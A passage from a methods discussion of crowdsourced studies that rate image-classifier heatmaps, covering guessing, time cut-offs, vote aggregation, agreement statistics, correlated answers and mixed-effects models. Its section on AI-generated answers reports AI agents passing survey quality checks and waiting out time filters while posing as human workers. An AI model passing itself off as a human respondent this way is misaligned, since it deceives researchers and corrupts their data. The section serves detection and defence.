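With $p = 0.70$ and $g = 0.30$, this gives 0.49 + 0.15 = 0.64. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens in general:

$$q - \frac{1}{2} = (1-g)\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

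Random guessing shrinks one network's lead over another by the share of answers that are guesses, but it doesn't reverse it. If the careless workers in Zunino and colleagues' study clicked at random, the guided network's lead on the photographs tested was probably larger than the results showed.

A smaller lead takes more answers to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

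$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(q - 0.5)^2} = \frac{1.96}{(q-0.5)^2}$$

answers, if they are all independent (answers from the same worker or about the same photograph usually aren't). That's 49 answers when $q$ is 0.70 and 100 when it is 0.64. So when 30% of answers are guesses, a study needs about twice as many.

A time filter that removes two thirds of the guesses and a tenth of the careful answers would leave 10 guesses and 63 careful answers out of every 100 original answers. The last row shows a slightly less accurate filter, which removes a fifth of the careful answers.

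| | Answers left of 100 | Share for A | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guessing | 100 | 0.70 | 49 |
| 30% guesses, no filter | 100 | 0.64 | 100 |
| Filter removes a tenth of careful answers | 73 | 0.67 | 66 |
| Filter removes a fifth of careful answers | 66 | 0.67 | 68 |

The better filter recovers half of the lost lead, but the chance of detecting the preference rises only from 80% to about 84%, because the study has 73 answers instead of 100. With the worse filter, the chance falls to about 79%. So a time filter does more to correct the size of the effect than to make it easier to detect. In this model, a filter helps detection only if the share of all answers it keeps is smaller than the square of the share of careful answers it keeps. The better filter meets this condition (0.73 against 0.81), and the worse one narrowly misses it (0.66 against 0.64).

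Researchers can make up for the loss by recruiting replacements, as both of Zimmermann and colleagues' studies did. In the 2023 study, they kept recruiting until 63 workers had passed for each network and type of example image. This also keeps the comparison balanced, since the filter might otherwise remove more answers about some networks than others. With the better filter in the table, a researcher who needs 66 usable answers has to collect about 90, which is still a little cheaper than collecting 100 without filtering.

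In a naming study, the share of wrong answers can be used to estimate the maximum amount of random guessing. Merkle and colleagues' workers chose from ten classes and "I don't know", so a random click would name a wrong class nine times out of eleven. They named a wrong class for only 4.36% of the unpruned network's regions, so even if every error was a random click, random clicks made up only about 5% of all answers. This calculation doesn't count workers who always chose "I don't know". It also can't be applied to the team's preference experiments, where workers may have been more tempted to guess because no answer could be wrong.

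### Fast answers that follow a cue

Random clicking is the easy case. A worker in a hurry is more likely to have a rule, such as picking the larger or redder region. If a share $f$ of answers are fast, and fast answers go to A with probability $s$, then

$$q = (1-f)p + fs$$

The minimum answer time can change which heatmaps win. Suppose careful people choose A's heatmaps over B's 60% of the time, 30% of answers are fast, and 80% of the fast answers go to B because its regions are larger. A then gets 0.42 + 0.06 = 48% of the votes and loses. If the minimum time removes two thirds of the fast answers and a tenth of the careful ones, A gets about 55% and wins. If it removes only the fast answers, and all of them, A gets 60%.

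The filtered result isn't obviously the right one. A company that plans to show heatmaps to its customers should probably keep the fast answers, since the customers will be in a hurry too. A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier's evidence makes sense on reflection would want to drop them. Dropping them changes the question from what people prefer to what they prefer after looking for a while, and the paper should describe it that way.

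Catch trials may miss these workers. In the 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested several simple strategies that a participant might use without understanding the task. One was to choose the copy of the photograph in which the patch hid less of the main object. To test this strategy, three of the researchers labelled the photographs by hand. With their labels combined by majority vote, the strategy was right about 70% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% for workers who saw example images. A worker could therefore ignore the examples, which the study was meant to test, and still do as well as the others.

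The same idea works for heatmaps. Before the study, a researcher can record which heatmap in each pair is larger, redder or closer to the centre. If fast answers follow one of these cues much more often than slow answers do, they aren't guesses. In the guessing example, the filter removes 20 guesses and 7 careful answers out of every 100, so about 55% of the discarded answers should favour A. If most of them favour B instead, workers were following a cue that pointed to B.

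Careful answers can also be fast. Participants in Müller and colleagues' naming experiments often needed less than a second, especially for regions that were easy to recognise, so a one-second minimum would have thrown out a large share of their answers. Most crowdworkers will be slower, since these participants were in a laboratory and had seen the class name beforehand. But a minimum time can also discard careful answers in preference studies, because people decide quickly when one heatmap is obviously better.

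Suppose people choose A 90% of the time for the easy half of the photographs and 50% for the hard half, or 70% overall. If a filter removes 30% of the answers about the easy photographs and none about the hard ones, A's share falls to 66%, because the filter has removed good answers and made a real preference look weaker.

### Choosing a cut-off

Researchers can set a minimum trial time by running a pilot in which colleagues who know the task do it as fast as they can while still looking at both heatmaps. Answers much faster than the fastest in the pilot are suspicious. Colleagues who have seen hundreds of heatmaps will be quicker than most workers, so this limit should exclude few careful workers.

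A better way, if the study has enough catch trials, is to find the time at which accuracy on them leaves chance. Suppose a pilot with two-option catch trials gave these invented results:

| Answer time | Catch trials right | Implied share of guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.5 s | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 55% | 90% |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 80% | 40% |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 95% | 10% |
| Over 2 s | 98% | 4% |

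If careful workers always get catch trials right, the share of guesses is twice the error rate on those trials. A cut-off of one second would remove answers that are nearly all guesses. Raising it to 1.5 seconds would remove more careful answers than guesses. Under the guessing model, removing a small group of answers makes a preference easier to detect only if the share of careful answers in that group is less than half the share in the whole study. The answers between 1 and 1.5 seconds don't meet that condition, so one second is the better choice here.

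Setting a cut-off from catch trials requires many of them, because estimating accuracy to within ten percentage points takes about 100 answers in a time band, and very fast answers may be rare. Catch trials are also easier than real ones, so people can answer them correctly in less time. The cut-off is therefore likely to be too low for the real trials, which is safer than too high if the aim is to keep careful answers.

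A filter can remove single answers or all of a person's answers. Quadri and colleagues applied their rule to single answers, while Zimmermann and colleagues excluded the whole session in both of their studies. If someone clicks at random, removing only their fast answers leaves their slower random clicks in the data. But excluding a person for one fast answer is too harsh, since anyone can click by accident. A reasonable compromise would be to drop each answer below the minimum time and exclude people who have many such answers.

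Whatever rule they use, researchers should set it before they see which classifier is ahead. Zimmermann and colleagues set all five of their 2021 checks before collecting data. Trying four cut-offs and reporting the one with the clearest result raises the chance of finding a "significant" preference where none exists above the usual 5%. The chance would be about 19% if the four analyses were independent, but it is lower because they share most of their answers. Researchers who can't run a pilot can still choose the cut-off from the answer times and catch trials, without looking at the votes.

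It also helps to report the result with and without the filter. If the winner is the same and its lead grows a little, as the guessing model predicts, readers needn't worry about the exact cut-off. If the winner changes, fast and slow workers were judging different things, which may be more interesting than either result alone. Zimmermann and colleagues left the rejected answers out of their 2023 analysis but included them in the published dataset, so anyone can test whether the ranking of the nine networks depends on them.

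Zhang and colleagues sorted trials into fast, medium and slow thirds instead of discarding answers below a cut-off. They included speed and its interaction with heatmap type in their statistical model, to estimate whether the difference between heatmaps depends on how long people looked. However, a third of trials always count as fast, even if everyone was careful, and guesses stay in the averages.

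### AI-generated answers

All of these checks are based on the assumption that careless answers come from people. Zunino and colleagues' study appeared in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, but researchers running new studies can't take this for granted.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of the quality checks in 6,000 trials, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. The agent wasn't tested on pairs of heatmaps, but one that can view images could presumably pass catch trials too.

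Such an agent can wait out a minimum trial time. The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, a secondary account of the study, lists completion times among the safeguards that Westwood considers increasingly ineffective. A person who copies questions into a chatbot will also tend to answer slowly. A time filter could even slightly increase the share of AI answers. If 5 of 100 answers come from AI and the filter leaves 73 answers, including all 5, the AI share rises from 5% to almost 7%.

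How often workers use AI is less clear. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) linked workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions on a research platform. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of these workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, since people who use AI to cheat might not donate their histories, and ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots.

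Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found much higher rates in a series of surveys with 250 participants. Participants used AI for under 10% of responses on Prolific, another platform, but for over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These rates probably differ from Guntuku's 1% because of the platform and the type of question. Guntuku's data come from a platform with a good reputation and cover more than 127,000 studies of many kinds, while Xu and Malkin looked for signs of AI in survey responses. Their study is small, but its figure for Mechanical Turk matters here because so many heatmap studies recruited workers there.

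Forced-choice trials give people who want to save effort less reason to use a chatbot, because clicking at random is much quicker than uploading two heatmaps and asking which is better. Still, half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's data involved questions with a fixed set of answers. The platform's AI detector covers only open-ended responses, so it would have missed these. An agent that operates the browser would remove the extra effort of uploading and asking, though Xu and Malkin saw no participants using one.

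Most of the signs researchers use to recognize AI-generated answers don't appear when workers click an answer instead of writing one. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. These 44 most often mentioned an AI-like writing style as a sign (63.6%), followed by overly fluent or generic answers.

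Unlike guesses, a chatbot's answers are likely to favour one kind of heatmap consistently, perhaps those that fit the object closely, so they affect the result in the same way as answers from workers who follow a cue. If many accounts use the same chatbot, its answers will be counted as the opinions of many people who seem to agree. In a naming study, a chatbot might recognise regions that people can't, which would make the heatmaps look more recognisable to people than they are.

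AI answers at Guntuku's rate would do little damage. In Merkle and colleagues' pre-study, the half-size network led by 53.4% to 46.6% among people who chose a side. If 1% of similar answers came from AI and all favoured the other network, the half-size network's share would drop by half a point. At 10%, it would drop to 48.1% and the other network would win. At 80%, the study would mostly measure the chatbot's choices.

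Behaviour may be a better clue to AI use than the answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance when agents imitated a particular kind of person, but the agents still left distinctive traces in their behaviour across the survey. Targeted instructions could hide any one of these traces, so the team combined several. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. In a heatmap study with no typing, the nearest equivalents are mouse movements and variation in answer times. People take longer on difficult pairs than on obvious ones, but an agent may not unless told to.

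Researchers can also leave some of the screening to the platform. Prolific checks participants' identities and offers its own tests for AI agents. According to *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific promises researchers twice the cost of any submission that these tests flag, but the guarantee doesn't cover agents that the tests miss.

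## How answers are combined into a verdict

A preference study produces thousands of separate answers, which the researcher combines into a single verdict, such as "people prefer classifier A's heatmaps". The calculation used can make a slight preference look strong or an uncertain one look certain.

### Majority voting

Zunino and colleagues used majority voting. The network that got more of a photograph's ten votes won that photograph, whether the split was 6–4 or 10–0.

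Counting photographs this way enlarges a small preference. Suppose each vote has a 60% chance of going to network A, whichever photograph it's about. With ten votes per photograph, A wins 63% of the photographs, loses 17% and ties on 20%. If the researcher leaves out the ties, A wins 79%. The effect grows with the number of voters:

| Votes per photograph | Photographs A wins if each vote has a 60% chance of going to A |
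| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A claim that people preferred A on 85% of the photographs is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of votes.

The guided network in Zunino and colleagues' study won 67% of the photographs, tied on 17% and lost 16%, which is close to the example with ten votes. But this doesn't mean that each vote had a 60% chance of going to the guided network, because some pairs of heatmaps are much easier to judge than others. The guided network got six to ten votes on each photograph it won and zero to four on each one it lost, so its share of all 13,210 votes could be anything from 49% to 82%. The extremes would require odd voting patterns, but 60% and 70% are both quite possible.

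The result rules out pure guessing, which would have produced ties on 24.6% of the photographs and given each network a win on about 38%.

Taking a majority vote on each photograph can even produce a different winner from counting all the votes together. Suppose A has a 95% chance of getting each vote on 30% of the photographs, and a 35% chance on the rest. A then gets 53% of the votes, but B wins 53% of the photographs and A only 37%. Both counts are legitimate. The share of votes measures how often a person prefers A's heatmap, and the share of photographs measures how often most people do. A paper could report both, ideally with the number of photographs at each split from 10–0 to 0–10.

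### Treating disagreement as error

Majority voting makes more sense when the question has a right answer, because extra votes then correct mistakes. If each worker is right 87% of the time and workers make their mistakes independently, the majority vote is right 95% of the time with three workers and 98% with five.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, went further and modelled the mistakes. They were testing written descriptions of single units inside image networks, so they asked Mechanical Turk workers which images contained a named thing, such as a lizard. On images with known labels, workers were wrong 13% of the time. The model assumes that every worker makes random mistakes at this rate, $\eta$. Suppose $a$ out of $m$ workers say that the lizard is there, and call the probability that it was there before anyone answered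 $\pi$. The probability after the answers is

$$P = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\pi)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

If 1% of images contain a lizard, two workers who say "yes" raise the probability that a lizard is present to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. A majority vote would count the lizard as present in both cases.

In the team's tests, the model did about as well as majority voting when it started with a probability of 1% for every image. It did much better when the starting probability came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It then reached similar accuracy at about a fifth of the cost.

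The drawback is that the verdict no longer depends only on people's answers, so Oikarinen and colleagues also reported results without SigLIP. The same description method came first either way. This is reassuring because that method had itself used SigLIP, so including SigLIP in the verdict could have favored it. A heatmap study that took its starting probabilities from the pointing game would have a similar problem, since its verdict would partly repeat the pointing game's result.

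A model like this could work well for naming studies, once someone extends it to more than two possible answers. It's a poor fit for preferences because it counts the minority's answers as mistakes. With a 13% error rate and an even starting probability, a 6–4 vote for A becomes a 98% probability that A is "right", although the other four workers may have given more weight to context. The model also assumes that mistakes are independent. If many workers follow the same misleading cue, adding more of them raises the calculated probability without making the verdict more accurate.

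### What agreement measures

Researchers often report how far workers agreed, as a check on the verdict. Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two answers about the same photograph, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two answers from anywhere in the study. For a choice between A and B, the average disagreement is the share of pairs that differ. For a numerical scale, it's usually the average squared difference. Alpha is 1 if workers always agree about each photograph but their answers vary between photographs. Alpha is 0 if knowing the photograph doesn't help to predict an answer.

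In Merkle and colleagues' Experiment 1, alpha was 0.086, which means that two workers' answers about the same pair of heatmaps differed 91% as much as two answers picked at random. In the pre-study, alpha was 0.13 for overlays (87% as much) and 0.24 for occlusion maps (76%).

A low alpha doesn't rule out an overall preference. Suppose workers choose A 80% of the time on every photograph. Two answers then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), whether they are about the same photograph or different ones, so alpha is 0 even though A has a large lead. If everyone instead chooses A on half the photographs and B on the other half, alpha is 1 but neither classifier leads. Alpha measures how much the answer depends on the photograph, so the overall preference needs a separate test.

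In Experiment 1, Merkle and colleagues also measured agreement by the standard deviation of the five answers to each question. Answers ran from −2 to +2. One answer at each point of the scale gives a standard deviation of 1.41, which the team took to indicate random answers. The average standard deviation was 1.00, which they read as a sign of some agreement.

However, 1.41 is too high for a random baseline. Five random answers are rarely all different, and they usually lie closer to their own average than to the middle of the scale. If workers pick all five options equally often, a single answer has a variance of 2, and a group of five has an expected variance of 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. The square root of 1.6 is 1.265, and the average standard deviation is even lower, because the average of the square roots is less than the square root of the average.

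Even this baseline is too easy to beat, because people don't use all points of a scale equally. If workers picked at random from only the three middle options, the expected variance would be 0.53 and the average standard deviation below 0.73. These workers would seem to agree more than the real ones did, even without looking at the heatmaps.

Alpha avoids this problem because it takes its baseline from the answers people gave. If the team calculated alpha from squared differences, a value of 0.086 implies that the same mix of answers would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.05 by chance, only slightly above the observed 1.00.

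The two measures also rank the comparisons differently:

| Pair | Alpha | Average standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned and half-size | 0.049 | 0.887 |
| Unpruned and 4-fold | 0.117 | 1.019 |
| Unpruned and 8-fold | 0.099 | 1.065 |
| Half-size and 4-fold | 0.081 | 0.989 |
| Half-size and 8-fold | 0.096 | 1.059 |
| 4-fold and 8-fold | 0.075 | 1.003 |

Workers agreed most about the unpruned and half-size networks as measured by standard deviation, but least as measured by alpha. This is probably because more workers answered "equally reasonable" for this pair, which makes answers more similar on every photograph, regardless of what the heatmaps look like.

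### Answers that aren't independent

Answers in these studies are not fully independent, although the usual test of a preference assumes they are. A worker who likes heat to cover the whole object will keep favouring the network with wider heatmaps, so their fiftieth answer adds less information than their first. Answers about the same photograph also tend to be alike, because everyone is looking at the same two heatmaps.

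In Merkle and colleagues' pre-study, workers shown overlays gave about 1,533 answers that chose between the half-size and the unpruned network, and 53.4% of them favoured the half-size one. If all these answers were independent, the lead would be

$$z = \frac{0.534 - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{1533}} \approx 2.7$$

standard errors away from an even split. A value above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level, so this looks like solid evidence.

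If each worker gives $m$ answers, and two answers from the same worker have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the overall share is larger by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 answers per worker and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 3.45. Dividing 2.7 by its square root leaves about 1.4, which is well within what chance could produce. Both numbers are assumptions, so it's worth seeing how much they matter:

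| Answers per worker | z if the correlation is 0.02 | z if the correlation is 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If a few workers give most of the answers, even a correlation between answers from the same worker that is too small to notice in the data can invalidate the result. Limiting the number of answers per worker is therefore an easy way to make a study more informative.

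The test statistics for the pre-study's other three comparisons are 2.7, 3.4 and 3.6 if all answers are independent, but only about 1.4, 1.8 and 1.9 if each worker gives 50 answers and answers from the same worker have a correlation of 0.05. With that correlation, none of the four comparisons would be significant alone. The same networks led in both display formats, which is some further evidence, but it would be stronger if the two formats had used different photographs.

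Photographs matter less here, because each one received only about three answers that chose a side. They would matter more if Merkle and colleagues used more raters per task, perhaps with fewer images, as they suggest for future work. If answers about the same photograph have a correlation of about 0.086, in line with alpha in Experiment 1, then collecting five answers on each of 500 photographs makes the variance 1.3 times what it would be with independent answers. Collecting the same 2,500 answers as 20 on each of 125 photographs makes it 2.6 times as large as with independent answers. Extra raters help to find out what people think of a particular photograph, but for an overall verdict it's better to spread the same number of answers over more photographs.

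In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 participants each rated three networks' maps for 20 pictures. The team compared the networks with a one-way analysis of variance, which assumes independent ratings, and got a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁰. Sixty-five people are too few to justify that much certainty, but the preference is probably real. Even if each person's 20 ratings of a network contained no more information than a single rating, the gap in perceived sufficiency between the ordinary and the adversarially trained network would be about six standard errors. The small number of pictures is a more serious limit on how far the finding generalizes.

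### Mixed-effects models

Mixed-effects models are the standard remedy, because they estimate how much workers and photographs differ and include this in the uncertainty. For a choice between A and B, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta + u_{\text{worker}} + v_{\text{photo}}$$

The first term, $\beta$, is the typical preference for A. It's 0 if there's no preference, and a 53.4% share corresponds to about 0.14. Each worker gets a personal shift $u$ and each photograph a shift $v$. In the model, the worker shifts follow one normal distribution and the photograph shifts follow another, and fitting the model estimates how wide each one is. If workers differ a lot, the uncertainty about $\beta$ grows, because a different group of workers might have given a different result.

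The same approach works when answers are scored as right or wrong. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used it to test whether explanations helped 99 participants judge an automated planner's decisions. The statistical model included a shift for each participant and each question. The coefficient for explanations was 1.34, which means they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8.

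Answers can vary more between photographs than between workers, so an analysis that accounts only for workers can miss the larger source of variation. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI's advice, some of them with GradCAM heatmaps. In the study's baseline model, the variance was 0.400 between images and 0.056 between participants. When images differ this much more than people do, recruiting more people soon stops helping, and the researcher needs more images.

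When people rate each classifier separately, a personal shift accounts for someone who gives high ratings to everything, but the gap between the classifiers may also differ from person to person. The statistical model therefore also needs a "random slope", which gives each worker their own gap. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether AI-written explanations help people understand visualisations of how a model works. The explanations raised ratings of understanding by about 0.35 on average, but the effect had a standard deviation of 0.49 between participants. If the effects follow a normal curve, the explanations lowered the ratings of about a quarter of the participants. A statistical model that assumes the same effect for everyone would not capture this variation and could understate the uncertainty of the average.

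That study also used a cluster bootstrap, a simpler method that makes fewer assumptions. The software draws participants at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and keeps each person's answers together. It recalculates the result for each of 1,000 such draws. The spread of the results shows how much the verdict depends on who took part. In a heatmap study, researchers would need to resample photographs as well.

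A mixed-effects model can also describe a typical case rather than an arbitrary one. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) studied how 50 crowdworkers read heatmaps over 150 sentences, and its model gave each worker and each sentence their own intercepts and slopes. The team averaged each prediction over all 7,500 combinations of worker and sentence so that no single worker or sentence could skew it.

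### Which photographs the verdict covers

The shifts for photographs let a researcher generalise only to other photographs like those in the study. Merkle and colleagues used photographs that all the networks in their pre-study had classified correctly, so their verdict doesn't cover heatmaps for misclassified photographs. Zunino and colleagues used photographs on which one network had already done better in the pointing game. No statistical model can correct for this kind of selection, because the data don't include the photographs that were left out.

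The verdict also depends on whether it covers only the object classes tested or objects in general. In Merkle and colleagues' naming experiment, accuracy was 4.6 percentage points lower with the 8-fold network's regions than with the unpruned network's. If all answers are independent, that drop is about 4.4 standard errors. But testing whether pruning makes objects in general harder to recognise means treating the ten classes as a sample. The change in accuracy varied so much between classes that its average has a standard error of 2.1 points, which makes the drop 2.2 standard errors, just short of the 2.26 that a test with ten classes requires. The evidence that pruning makes other classes harder to recognise is therefore much weaker than the evidence for these ten.

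### One trained copy of each network

A network usually starts training with random weights and processes the training images in random order. Some methods also switch off random units during training (dropout). As a result, two networks with the same design and training data end up different.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 copies of a network for each setting, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. The image networks were about equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, a copy's accuracy typically differed from the average by half a percentage point or less. But copies that gave the same answer for an image could base it on different parts of the image, according to four heatmap methods, none of which was GradCAM.

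Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained the final layers of each network ten times and compared the hottest 5% of the copies' GradCAM heatmaps. The overlap between two copies' regions averaged 81% of their combined area for VGG-16, but only 41% for DenseNet-161. Copies retrained in full might well differ more. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* compared two independently trained copies of InceptionV3, another image classifier, and found considerable differences with every heatmap method it tested.

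This is a problem for any study that attributes people's preference for certain heatmaps to a training method. Merkle and colleagues derived all their pruned networks from a single VGG-16. Zunino and colleagues trained three copies of each network to measure accuracy, but the heatmaps in their human study apparently came from one guided network and one ordinary network. If people prefer the guided network's heatmaps, the guidance may have improved them, or that copy may have turned out unusually well. One copy of each network isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Collecting more votes would only make it more certain that people prefer this particular network's heatmaps to the other's.

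Researchers can test this without collecting more answers by spreading the same number over several pairs of copies. For example, 2,400 answers could cover six pairs, with 400 answers each. If the guided network's heatmaps win in all six, the probability of all six pairs favoring the same type of network by chance is about 3%. With five pairs it would be 6%, so six is the minimum for significance if the analysis counts only which network won each pair. A mixed-effects model can also use the size of each lead, with a separate adjustment for each pair. For pruning, each pair should start from a separately trained parent network, because pruned versions of the same parent share the chance effects of its training.

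It would also help to show workers heatmaps from two unpruned copies of the network that were trained the same way. If people prefer one of these copies to the other by 53% to 47%, a lead of that size for a pruned network is no evidence that pruning helped.

One trained copy of each network is enough to compare two finished networks, such as two that a company could install. The company doesn't need to know why people prefer one network's heatmaps, but retraining could change which heatmaps they prefer.
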